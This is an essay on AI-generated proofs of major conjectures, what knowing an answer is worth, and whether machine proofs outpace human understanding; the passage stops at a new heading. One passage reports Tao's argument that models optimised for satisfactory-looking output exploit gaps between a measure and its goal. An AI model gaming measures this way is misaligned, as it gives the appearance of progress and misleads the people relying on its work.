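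Doubt also accumulates when a result rests on several conjectures. If five independent conjectures each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. This is one reason mathematicians label theorems that depend on a conjecture as conditional, instead of treating a popular conjecture as fact.

*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) gives an example of an unsurprising proof with a useful consequence. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured, roughly, that if a polynomial in many yes-or-no variables has low degree, always gives values between 0 and 1, and varies a reasonable amount, then at least one variable has a noticeable influence on it. They showed that if the conjecture is true, quantum computers have no enormous advantage at answering yes-or-no questions about a long random string of bits, as measured by the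 number of bits they look up. The proof in November 2026 ruled out a class of quantum speed-ups. Aaronson says most experts never believed in these speed-ups, but until then nobody could exclude them.

### When the answer is no

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if you choose its spacing carefully. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², so every point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65. If you shrink the grid so that this distance becomes 1, there are about eight unit-distance pairs per point, since each pair contains two points. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but the number of pairs per point in a grid still grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement.

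According to ChatAI's *OpenAI Claims AI Solved One of Math's Most Famous Problems* (2026), researchers had believed for decades that variations on the square grid were the best possible. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. The new arrangements come from towers of number fields, and Tech Jack Solutions gives an explicit exponent of about 1.014. For a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2, while the square grid gives eight pairs per point at distance √65. The new arrangements therefore produce more pairs than the grid only when n is enormous.

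The refutation showed mathematicians that they cannot bring the upper bound of about n^(4/3), which dates from 1984, down close to n. The exact growth rate is still open, so they can now ask how far the exponent in the lower bound can be raised above 1.014 and how far the one in the upper bound can be reduced below 1.333. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt called the disproof the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found "exciting in itself".

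This case makes a yes-or-no answer look more useful than it is, because mathematicians also got the construction. If OpenAI had said only that the conjecture was false, geometers would have known to stop looking for a proof, but they would have had no hint to use number fields.

### A hundred days of work

Even a bare verdict tells researchers which way to work. Suppose that a researcher has 100 days to spend on a conjecture. Each day in the right direction has a 1% chance of success, and a day in the wrong direction has none. If she knows the answer, her chance of succeeding within 100 days is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If she doesn't, she has to decide how many days to spend on a proof and how many on a refutation:

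| Her confidence that it is true | Best split without the answer | Chance of success | Days needed to reach 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 on a proof, 50 on a refutation | 39% | 200 |
| 80% | 100 on a proof | 51% | 156 |
| 95% | 100 on a proof | 60% | 110 |

If she is 50% confident that the result is true, the answer saves her 100 days. At 95% it saves about ten, because she would have spent all her time on a proof anyway, and the answer only removes the 5% chance of wasting it. In this model it makes sense to divide the 100 days only if her confidence is between about 27% and 73%.

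The starting odds that a conjecture is false depend on where it comes from. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release (21%). Some of the other results may be refutations by a general argument, so the true share of refutations could be higher. In Jin and colleagues' count of named problems that authors reported settling with AI, 35% were refutations, and in Jenne and colleagues' random sample of recent conjectures, counterexamples outnumbered proofs. A conjecture from last month's preprint is therefore a much better candidate for splitting effort between proof and refutation than one that has survived for 50 years.

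The model undervalues days spent trying to prove a false statement or refute a true one. While Moshkovitz and others tried to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, some of its doubters looked for fast algorithms that would refute it. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm that was much faster than expected, though not fast enough to refute the conjecture. Their algorithm is still useful now that we know the conjecture is true. A failed proof can also show where a counterexample might be.

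Knowing that a result is true may help most with deciding when to give up. A researcher who has failed for 80 days might start to wonder whether the statement is false, or whether the standard axioms can settle it at all. A formal proof rules out both possibilities. OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture imitated this knowledge by telling the model to assume that a proof existed. The assumption is harmless if the conjecture is true, but if the conjecture is false, the model will keep looking for a proof that doesn't exist.

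### Checking an outline against the answer

A mathematician who knows that a result is true can reject any lemma that contradicts it, however convincing the lemma's proof looks. For example, if the Riemann hypothesis were known to be true, mathematicians could reject any lemma implying that the number of primes up to x differs from the logarithmic integral li(x) by more than x^0.6 for arbitrarily large x. If the Unique Games Conjecture were known to be true, a fast algorithm that always finds a cut at least 90% as large as the maximum would imply that P = NP, so a referee who received a paper presenting one should start by looking for a mistake.

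A refutation can be just as useful for this. Alpöge's counterexample showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three dimensions but left the two-dimensional case open. Any proof outline for two dimensions that would also work in three must be wrong. Before reading the details, a mathematician can ask where the argument uses the fact that there are only two variables.

The answer is harder to use as support for a lemma. If a lemma implies a theorem, learning that the theorem is true makes the lemma more likely, but only to the extent that the theorem was in doubt. The lemma's new probability is its old one divided by the theorem's old one. So a lemma at 30% rises to 60% if experts had given the theorem a 50% chance, but only to about 32% if they had given it 95%. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture using a more natural error-correcting code, the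 half-space code. She can now look for one without worrying that the conjecture is false, but she doesn't know whether that code will work.

### What a bare answer leaves out

In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought it would destroy mathematics, because mathematicians develop new concepts and methods while they search for proofs. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) build on this thought experiment and argue that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable.

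The history of the four-colour theorem supports the second half of their claim. Kempe's 1879 proof was wrong, but in 1890 Percy Heawood used its main idea to prove that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken later built on the same idea. If an oracle had told Kempe's contemporaries that the theorem was true, they would have known the result without having a method.

Erdős problem 1196 shows the same thing with a machine proof. Knowing only that the result was true would have settled the problem, but the proof's random rule for moving from a number to its divisors then helped to solve several others. The extensions of the Riemann proof to number fields also needed the argument itself, because knowing that the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions does not tell anyone whether it holds for every number field. Axiom's paper uses Alpöge and Claude's strategy and moves the construction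 to a different setting. It took nine days, and the website hosting the paper lists the human understanding of it as "some parts". A method can therefore be transferred before people fully understand it, provided that a person or a model has the method.

A true statement may also lack the numbers or methods that people need to use it. Under the Unique Games Conjecture, the problem is hard when there are enough labels, but the conjecture doesn't specify how many. OpenAI's October release included a positive answer to a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, though most experts had expected a negative one. The answer is that for every operation on a quantum computer's memory, there is a lookup table that would let the computer carry it out efficiently. Aaronson notes that the paper gives no efficient way to construct the table, which limits how people can use the result.

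Some conjectures, if true, supply numbers that existing proofs leave unknown. In the 1930s, mathematicians proved an estimate of how evenly primes are spread among the possible remainders when a prime is divided by a given number. The estimate contained a constant that nobody could calculate, because nobody could rule out a *Siegel zero*, a badly placed real zero of an L-function. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, there are no such zeros, and the estimate doesn't need the unknown constant.

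Mathematicians disagree about whether the answer alone is worth caring about. A year before Alpöge's release, Jordan Ellenberg said of a hypothetical huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, "I just don't care that that exists" (quoted in Cutts, *AI is turning math into a science*, 2026). Henry Yuen, by contrast, wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he deeply cared about the answers in an earlier batch of OpenAI results. One answer was that the hardness of the closest vector problem, a question about grids of points that bears on cryptography, no longer depends on an assumption like Unique Games.

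Both reactions are reasonable given the problems they were about. Nearly everyone already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so Ellenberg would have learned little from being told only that it was true. Computer scientists often need to know whether a fast algorithm can exist, and learning that none can is useful to them even without an explanation.

### Does the answer make a proof easier to find?

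If knowing that a theorem is true helps people find a readable proof, then readable proofs should sometimes appear soon after machine proofs, and a few have. Lamzouri announced a simpler proof about the zeros of the zeta function three weeks after Claude's. An even faster example is in a preprint on Stark's conjectures, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mathstodon. On 29 September an independent researcher, Imran Zaidi, sent its two authors a proof of some remaining cases he had obtained with language models. It seemed correct, but they did not find it "easy or fun to check". By the next day they had used a model to generate their own proof, and they then spent several days checking and polishing it.

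The paper presents its result as an answer, for real quadratic fields, to the twelfth problem on Hilbert's famous 1900 list. According to the paper, much of the proof uses ad hoc tricks, and nobody yet has a more conceptual understanding of it.

Neither case shows that knowing the answer helped in itself. Lamzouri could study Claude's argument. The Stark preprint says the work drew only on an earlier paper by the same mathematicians and a few initial ideas, but they had seen Zaidi's proof. A model also wrote the first draft, and much of the work was already in the earlier paper. The mathematicians might have finished just as quickly if someone had merely asked them to try. Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the answer either, since he started from the formula.

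The four-colour theorem is evidence against the claim that knowing a result is true helps mathematicians find a short proof of it. They had known the theorem was true since 1976, but the simpler proof that followed about 20 years later still needed a computer. Perhaps no short proof exists, in which case this knowledge could not have helped anyone find one.

The race over Unique Games does not seem to be a better test, although the rumour of a proof reached other researchers before the proof did. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT began receiving messages about the rumour on 11 September. Three days later, Minzer and two graduate students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang, posted a 95-page proof of a related statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture. The conjecture implies that even if three colours are enough for a graph, finding a valid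 colouring with any larger fixed number of colours is NP-hard. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that the three had completed their proof months earlier and were still writing it up.

The rumour only made them publish sooner, and they noted on the first page that the mathematics was complete but the presentation was not what they wanted. In the one case where researchers had only news of the answer, that news led to a less polished paper rather than a new proof. News of a solution can also reduce the incentive to write a readable version, as the mathematician David Bessis has argued.

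Researchers could run an inexpensive, direct test of how much it helps a model to know whether a conjecture is true. They could take a few hundred recently settled conjectures that the model has not seen, tell it the correct answer for a random half, and compare how often it finds a valid proof or refutation in each half. They could then repeat the experiment with a one-page outline of the known argument, to measure how much more the outline helps than the answer alone.

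## Does AI displace mathematical understanding?

Until recently, mathematicians nearly always had to understand a hard theorem before they could prove it, so they could treat a solved problem as a sign that understanding had grown. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that AI may break this connection. He based the essay on his public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July and finished it in August, three months before Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Tao asks what mathematicians want from research if models will soon do a reasonable share of research-level work, which he treats as an assumption rather than a prediction.

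### What used to come with a solution

Tao writes that mathematicians want to solve problems, build theories, train students, sustain a community and create work of lasting beauty. In the past, progress on one of these goals usually brought progress on the rest. A hard problem might lead to a new technique, which other researchers would take up, their students would learn and somebody would explain in a textbook. Mathematicians didn't have to spell out their goals besides solving problems, because the number of problems solved was a good enough measure of progress on the others.

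Tao expects the substitute to fail because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. He thinks AI makes this likely because models are optimized for output that looks satisfactory, which makes them unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. He adds that AI companies profit most from achievements that are easy to count and announce.

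Even when a mathematician understands a proof, that understanding doesn't always spread to others. Thurston understood his proofs about foliations, but his theorems still drove people out of the field. When he later decided to pass on his ways of thinking, he was able to explain them. If a machine produces a proof, there may be nobody who can do that.

Tao starts from the goal of solving as many problems as possible and repairs it each time he finds something missing. This gives five stages:

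| Stage | What may still be wrong afterwards |
|---|---|
| Generate a proof | It may be false |
| Verify it | Nobody may be able to follow it |
| Explain it | Other mathematicians may not have absorbed or used it |
| Digest it | The field may still have only the first, clumsy version |
| Canonicalize it | |

Models have enormously sped up generating and verifying proofs. Their explanations have flawless spelling and formatting, but Tao complains that they often dwell on trivialities and hurry past whatever is new. He also thinks a proof can be too polished. When a person finds a step hard, their written proof usually shows it, perhaps through an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers learn where to slow down. Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling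 through such papers. Klowden and Tao call a proof "odorless" if it passes every formal test but teaches readers much less than they would expect about the surrounding field.

Authors and their tools can help with digestion, but Tao says they can't complete it, because other people have to absorb the mathematics. He considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage. Many applications become possible only after it, and AI models learned from theories that people had already gone over several times.

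### Should anyone release a proof they can't explain?

Based on this list, Tao proposes that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on their result shouldn't publish it, and that mathematicians should regard a proof nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

Alpöge could not have met this standard in November, since he says he has not mastered large parts of the argument. The number theorist Brian Conrad told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, another number theorist, disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, published under his blog name (Persiflage, 2026), and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He thinks Conrad's objection belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. He compares Alpöge to someone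 who finds the right book in a library of all possible books, though he later agreed with a reader that this makes Alpöge sound too passive. He concludes that the work on the Riemann hypothesis can begin now that mathematicians have a proof they can try to read.

Tao's rule makes sense for journals, where publication brings credit and takes referees' time, so it is fair to expect authors to be able to explain what they are asking others to check. It would be a bad rule for deciding whether to release a proof at all. About two weeks after Alpöge's release, other people had shortened his proof, extended it to some number fields and written it out in prose. They could not have done this if he had kept the files until he was ready to lecture on them.

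Tao uses "incomplete" to mean that work on the problem isn't finished, which Calegari's conclusion also implies. The Lean proof has no missing logical steps, though calling it incomplete might suggest to an outsider that the Riemann hypothesis is still in doubt.

### Less, later or less important?

When people worry that AI displaces understanding, they may mean that mathematicians will understand less than they do now. They may mean that understanding will lag further behind proof, or that it will matter less whether anybody understands. These claims need different evidence. For an illustration with invented numbers, imagine a field that used to produce 20 proofs a year and digest all of them:

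| Proofs per year | Before AI | If models help people read | If people stop reading closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Digested | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Added to the backlog | 0 | 170 | 190 |

If AI models help mathematicians read, the field learns 50% more mathematics each year than it used to, but it falls further behind because it understands only 15% of what is new. If mathematicians stop reading closely, they fall further behind and also understand less than before. Neither case settles whether it matters that so many proofs go unread.

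### Can people use what nobody understands?

*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) gives the best practical argument that understanding will still matter. Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, thinks understanding and usefulness can't be separated. People can't just ask mathematicians for an answer and skip the explanation, because people who are missing a crucial piece of understanding can't tell what they need to know and usually ask the wrong question. This is why applied mathematics often takes close collaboration between people with different expertise.

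An unreadable solution leaves something similar to technical debt in software, the extra work that programmers put off when they take a shortcut. The problem is no longer listed as open, but somebody still has to work out why the answer is true. Cohn calls an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all". He finds AI solutions are often cryptic, poorly motivated and full of unnecessary calculation. They may contain new and important ideas, but going through them carefully can be awful.

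He contrasts the work of two mathematicians. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for solving a problem that Cohn had worked on for years, and her solution opened lines of research that he could join. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a question about sums of whole numbers, has had little impact because the mathematical community has not been able to understand it.

Mochizuki's case is weaker evidence than it looks because many number theorists believe his proof has a serious gap, though Cohn gives it the benefit of the doubt. Nobody wants to build on a theorem that might be false, and a Lean certificate removes that worry. Miller's theorem about testing for primes became unconditional in November, although nobody could explain the new proof. So an answer can be useful without an explanation when somebody has already worked out what would follow from it.

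Cohn's view is harder to defend in cases where a machine's *method* proved useful before people understood it, such as Axiom's extension of the Riemann proof to new number fields. Models can also choose the right question to some extent, since the Bolzano system found a better assumption for the Czech workshop's false conjecture. In both cases, though, people had picked the problem and knew why they cared about it.

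Throughout the thousands of years of history that Cohn appeals to, only people could apply mathematics. If models can understand a proof well enough to apply it, the historical pattern may not continue. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's October papers could do all sorts of new things with them. He thinks this is one more reason to keep human understanding central, but acknowledges an exception for anyone happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well.

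Some people may be happy to let AI displace mathematical understanding. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) warns that universities and funders will be tempted to conclude that they no longer need to pay for human comprehension, because software can now produce and check proofs. This is a poor inference, since someone still has to decide what to prove and recognise whether a formal statement captures it, but administrators may make it anyway.

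Usefulness is also only part of why people want to understand mathematics. Cohn mentions curiosity, and says that understanding how the world works helps make life meaningful. People still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players for decades. Human understanding of mathematics could likewise become less useful in practice without becoming less valuable to the people who have it.

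### Must a proof make sense to somebody?

Several philosophers and mathematicians argue that a proof nobody understands lacks most of what makes proofs worth having. For De Toffoli and Duede, mathematics differs from other subjects because a proof offers reasons that don't depend on trust. Mathematicians trust one another's theorems all the time, but in principle they can check a whole proof themselves. This is why De Toffoli and Duede want proofs to be intelligible and shareable. The community also relies on many readers to catch errors over time, and those readers can do this only if they can follow the argument.

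This describes well what people gain from an ordinary proof. But the words "in principle" are a problem, because someone with enough patience could in principle read all 17 million lines of Alpöge's code, where every step follows a known rule. If De Toffoli and Duede mean that people must be able to check a proof in practice, then the code fails, but Liu's 700-page prose version may pass. They could then consistently say that Alpöge released a certificate and that Liu, if the paper holds up, wrote the first proof. The certificate still wouldn't be an "empty triumph", as their article's title calls it, because Liu's paper follows a rewritten version of the certificate.

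Weatherall and Wolfson make a more ambitious argument in the 2026 version of their paper. They reject the view, held by many philosophers, that an ordinary proof is good because somebody could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. In their view, logicians designed formal systems to describe the arguments mathematicians already accepted, much as physicists design theories to describe planets. Mercury's orbit shifts slightly in a way that Newton's theory doesn't predict, and this counts against the theory. Likewise, they argue, if mathematicians came to accept an argument that no known system could express, logicians would start looking for a better system.

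Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness isn't enough to make a proof valuable, because a correct proof may establish something nobody cares about, or do so in a way nobody can learn from. They use famous errors to argue that correctness isn't necessary either. Henri Poincaré asserted that if a closed three-dimensional space matches the sphere according to a certain way of counting holes, it must be the sphere. He later found a counterexample, built from a dodecahedron. The mistake led him to ask whether a stricter test would work, and this question became the Poincaré conjecture. By their count, work on the conjecture has earned three Fields Medals, plus a fourth that the winner declined.

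An obvious objection to the example is that Poincaré's error was valuable because of the correct mathematics that followed, and that a false proof doesn't justify anyone in believing the theorem. Weatherall and Wolfson concede this, but reply that value belongs to the whole process of making, criticising and repairing arguments, and that errors contribute to it as correct proofs do. This is a convincing account of how mathematics develops, but it doesn't address the question of somebody who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

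They also go too far in saying that a proof no human can understand does not contribute to what mathematicians do. Such a proof surely contributes something if it makes many conditional theorems unconditional. A reviewer of their paper argued that a well-written AI proof would be worth more to mathematics than a human genius's proof that nobody ever sees. They agree, but say that the AI proof would be valuable only insofar as it gets human mathematicians thinking. GPT-5.4 Pro's solution of Erdős problem 1196 easily meets this standard, since mathematicians used its idea to solve several other problems. Their position is therefore a reason not to count unread machine proofs as finished contributions, but not a reason to reject machine proofs in general.

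*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) describes a proof as an invitation to a conversation and calls a machine-verified but unreadable proof "an intellectual dead end", like *Principia Mathematica*, the enormous work in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead derived mathematics from logic. The Riemann proof is a counterexample, because it was unreadable when it appeared, yet hundreds of people came to hear Jack Thorne talk about it eleven days later. The comparison with *Principia* is also weak. Weatherall and Wolfson consider Gottlob Frege's earlier attempt at the same project, which contained a contradiction, one of the most productive mistakes in the history of mathematics, because it stimulated the work that led to modern set theory and to Gödel's and Turing's theorems.

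### Theorems that nobody reads

Defenders of machine proofs often reply that mathematicians have always used theorems without reading the proofs. A reader of Calegari's blog gives the classification of finite simple groups as an example. The reader writes that mathematicians accept the classification as true although nobody understands the whole proof, so if Conrad objects to Alpöge's release, he should reject the classification too.

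The reply works against the claim that a mathematician may not *rely* on a proof she hasn't understood, since almost every research paper would break that rule. It also shows that a community can understand a proof that no single member fully understands. Different group theorists understood different parts of the classification, and somebody could answer questions about each part.

For that reason, the reply doesn't address the complaint that *nobody* understands a proof. A number theorist who cites the classification relies on other people's understanding of it. On the day Alpöge released his files, she would have had no one to rely on for large parts of the argument. She could have asked Claude, which may be a reasonable substitute if a model's explanations are reliable, but Pixton's experience suggests checking them.

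The difference may not last. As people work through the Riemann proof, specialists will probably each come to know a part of it, as they do with the classification. Group theorists also face the reverse problem, since they have to keep finding younger people to learn a proof that its original authors understood.

### Harder problems and bigger thoughts

Michael Freedman, a Fields Medallist who works at Harvard and at the AI company Logical Intelligence, sees the models mainly as teachers. Freedman (2026) reports in *Mathematicians* that they have already made mathematicians study harder than at any time since school, because the models are equally capable in every field and people have to hurry to keep up. He advises mathematicians to learn everything they can from the models about a problem and its context, and to push the models until they get stuck. In his view, a problem that a model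 simply solves wasn't hard enough, and people should leave the loose ends to AI and think about the central questions of their fields.

A mathematician who follows this advice will know far more about the area around her problem than she could have learned alone, which is a good answer to the claim that people will understand less. Vasiliy Neckrasov's account of finding the right tool without reading a 500-page textbook suggests that ordinary researchers benefit too, although he presumably learned less of the material than someone who read the whole book.

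Cohn argues in his essay that nobody can absorb deep understanding passively, even from a skilled teacher or a private tutor. People have to question what they learn and reconstruct it for themselves, which is why mathematics classes include problems. By this argument, a model could be very good for understanding if it explains the background and leaves the hard part to a person, but bad for it if it does the hard part itself. Freedman's advice leaves the hard part to people for as long as there are problems on which the models get stuck.

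It is uncertain how long that will be. On 14 November, six days before Alpöge's announcement, Freedman posted a list of four of the most intractable problems for people to think about, including the Riemann hypothesis. His advice also does nothing about the backlog, because if mathematicians move on whenever a model solves their problem, nobody works out what the solution means. It therefore doesn't address the worry that understanding is lagging behind proof, and following it could make the lag worse.

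Jeremy Avigad, whose definition of understanding as a set of abilities appeared at the start, is also hopeful, but he concedes more to the view that AI displaces understanding. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) writes that solving the usual kinds of problem becomes decoupled from understanding when people let AI do the work. He thinks mathematics will survive this because its lasting product is a culture of careful reasoning, with a language and abstractions that help people think, and people will still need that. Like Freedman, he recommends working on harder problems, and he also tells mathematicians to think bigger thoughts.

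In 1853 the young Riemann offered Gauss three possible lecture topics, and Gauss reportedly chose the one Riemann was least prepared for. The lecture introduced the general idea of a curved space of any dimension, which Einstein used decades later in general relativity. Avigad, who credits the point to Matthew Ballard, uses this example to argue that training that rewards models for solving problems could never have measured the value of Riemann's choices, because the benefits were too spread out and took too long to arrive.

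The argument shows only that one way of training models won't directly reward this kind of work, which leaves open whether a model trained that way could do it. Riemann wasn't rewarded for general relativity either, yet the theory uses his geometry. Avigad's own definition of understanding also makes the question harder to settle than his optimism suggests. If understanding consists of abilities, and communities and neural networks can have it too, then a group of mathematicians with good models may understand more than ever while each person in it understands less. Someone who shares Thurston's concern with people would call that a loss.

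### Is an unreadable proof just badly written?

Letovsky suspects that models' proofs may be hard to understand because of how they are written. For his thesis, he had software search a program for familiar patterns and replace each one with a reference to a library, so that a programmer would see a short list of things she already knew. The software sometimes had to rewrite the program into an equivalent form before a pattern became visible. He asks whether an opaque proof might also have an equivalent version that people would find much clearer.

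Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, has evidence that there is room for improvement. Aryal compared each proof with its expanded form, in which the lemmas' proofs replace the lemmas, to estimate how much the proof could gain from logical compression and how much of that it achieved. The figures for AI-written and human-written proofs were:

| Share of the available compression achieved | AI-written proofs | Mathlib |
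|---|---|---|
| All proofs | 31% | 73% |
| Proofs that call no automation | 55% | 86% |

Even without automation (commands such as `omega`), the AI-written proofs leave much more repetition in place. But Mathlib's volunteers review and revise what goes into their library, so Aryal is comparing first drafts with edited work. Human first drafts might also do badly. Cohn says that people's work often goes through a messy stage too, but that they try hard not to leave it there.

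Letovsky's reply therefore refutes the claim that machine proofs are unreadable by nature. The cycle double cover proof was readable from the start, and the Riemann proof soon became much shorter. Freedman found another reason for hope in OpenAI's October papers, which sometimes contain several different proofs of the same theorem. He used to picture true statements as points of sky behind a willow tree, whose branches are proofs and cover only some of the points. He now pictures a jungle in which many overlapping branches cover most points. If he is right, a theorem with a horrible proof may well have a pleasant one too.

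However, even if compressing a proof makes it quicker to read, someone still has to read and understand it. Letovsky himself suggests that comprehensibility and insight may need to be distinguished.

He also accuses people who complain about a lack of insight of changing the standard for intelligence. When a computer passes a test of intelligence, such as playing chess or proving theorems, people tend to say that the test didn't measure real intelligence. This may be true of some critics, but mathematicians made the same complaint about the four-colour proof in 1976, when nobody was claiming that the IBM mainframe was intelligent. The complaint is about what readers get from a proof, so it would apply equally to a proof by a person who hid their reasoning.

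### What specialists found in October

If machine proofs contained no new ideas, there would be little to understand in them beyond the fact that the theorems are true. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gave specialists in many fields a chance to check. Two days later, the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts began publishing *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), which eventually collected more than a hundred short reactions. The first six are mostly about the shock. Xiaolei Wu found that the group theory section contained almost all the major open problems in the field. Tim Santens had considered one of the number theory results, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Nicholas Williams said mathematicians had learned many new facts but would need a while to digest the papers. Henry Bradford felt disoriented and worried about the next generation. Henry Wilton cared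 about more than a dozen of the solved problems but had not yet read any of the solutions in detail.

Only Roman Sauer described an idea in the proofs. Sauer often uses a trick from ergodic theory that replaces a geometric space with a more flexible object made of layers. Sauer and Sabine Braun used it in a paper, and Hannah Alpert later extended their work in another. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. Sauer was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative".

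Six reactions from the first days can't speak for a hundred, but other specialists commented elsewhere. The table sorts the comments by what they say about ideas:

| Who | Result | New ideas? |
|---|---|---|
| Dana Moshkovitz | Unique Games Conjecture | Yes, a completely new construction |
| Roman Sauer | Two problems, 207 and 335 | A known trick in surprising new places |
| A commenter on X | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | "Nothing much" |
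| Frank Calegari | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Comments on the strength of the result |
| Alex Kontorovich | One of the October proofs | Comments on the size of the achievement |
| Santens, Wu, Williams | Various | Comment on the results |
| Wilton | Various | Had not yet read them closely |

Moshkovitz most clearly reports a new idea. Proofs about the hardness of approximation often rely on a *code*, a way of writing information with so much repetition that a quick random test can catch errors. In texts that Aaronson published, she says the model invented a bizarre recursive code unlike the two that researchers normally use. She says there is a lot to learn from "the aliens", but she found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI, and had to use OpenAI's model Astra to assemble some of the main claims from remarks scattered through the text.

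People disagreed about how original the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was. It showed that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8; nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. Leech and colleagues set two comments on its originality side by side. The commenter on X saw hardly anything new, and the paper containing the proof presents its contribution as a new sieve and a way of making two existing methods compatible. Calegari called it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. These views don't conflict, because an old method can go further than anyone expected. Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers, told a reporter that one of the October proofs would have earned a person "an instant Fields Medal" (The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics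 reels after new OpenAI release* (2026)). That praises the achievement but doesn't address how new the ideas were.

Just before the release, Avigad wrote that AI solutions to open problems all had a similar character because the models cobbled together available techniques. The solutions to Sauer's two problems fit this description, but Sauer also says that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply repeatedly. The Unique Games proof fits it much less well. Leech and colleagues describe another proof that took an unexpected route. It concerns whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The same question for whole numbers was settled in 1970, and researchers hoped to extend the answer to fractions by finding a formula that defines the whole numbers within them. They never found one, and OpenAI's proof doesn't use one. However, the proof relies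 on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

In the spring, Freedman thought AI could complete what people already knew. In the summer he thought it could reach anything lying between known ideas, and after 6 October he thought it could do somewhat more. He admits that nobody knows how to tell whether an idea is new or a mixture of many old facts. At least some of the October proofs contain ideas that specialists want to learn, so the backlog does real harm.

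### How far behind are the readers?

Mathematicians can fall behind by taking longer over each proof or by having more proofs to read. They now seem to digest proofs of well-known results quickly. In one case described in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), five mathematicians published a digested version of an AI result on the same day, and the result entered the literature within weeks. Geelen's and Oum's versions of the cycle double cover proof also came out within weeks, whereas a simpler proof of the four-colour theorem took about 20 years.

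People badly wanted to understand all of these results. The same paper describes another AI result that was still in dispute after four weeks because mathematicians could not agree on whether the formal statement expressed the claimed result. Tao reports that the Erdős problems website had already collected dozens of AI-generated proofs by August. Many were probably correct, but no expert had volunteered to check a substantial number of them, and some of the people who submitted proofs said they weren't qualified to check them. Wilton expected that checking and digesting the October proofs on the problems he cared about would take months.

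Some of the delay comes from reading statements. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* examines a collection of August results in which the checked proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements that people have to audit take up 55.6 kilobytes, about 379 times less. The statements fill perhaps 20 pages, but they include 218 definitions written specially for these results rather than taken from a library that other people have already examined. Better engineering could shorten the statements further, but someone who knows the subject would still have to read them.

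There is good evidence that understanding is falling further behind proof across mathematics, even though people come to understand the most famous results faster than before. There is much less evidence that mathematicians understand less than they used to. Freedman says they are studying harder, and Pixton finds conversations with models slightly helpful, but nobody appears to have measured what mathematicians who use models know compared with those who don't. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) points out that mathematicians have long experience of knowing that a result is true before anyone understands it. In those cases people later worked to understand the results, but there were far fewer of them.

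## Who will do the work of understanding, and what rewards it?

Somebody has to spend hours or weeks understanding each proof in the backlog. That time mattered little when proofs were hard to find. Now that a model can sometimes write one in an hour, the scarce resource is the attention of people who can tell whether a proof is interesting and work out why it succeeds.

Suppose a field gets 100 new proofs a month and its experts have time to understand 40. The backlog grows by 60 a month and reaches 720 after a year. If the experts take the proofs in order, one arriving then will wait 18 months.

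| | New proofs a month | Digested a month | Waiting after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40 | 720 |
| Twice as many proofs | 200 | 40 | 1,920 |
| Twice as many readers | 100 | 80 | 240 |

This field would digest twice as many proofs if it had twice as many readers, but a larger supply of proofs would not increase the number. Many of the 720 may not be worth reading, and experts who always picked the best 40 could be better off than before. But picking them also takes attention. Scientific American reports that journal editors already receive more AI proofs than they can vet. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, told the magazine that AI can be extremely helpful, but that this benefit is getting small "compared to the huge mess around it".

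### Credit for being first

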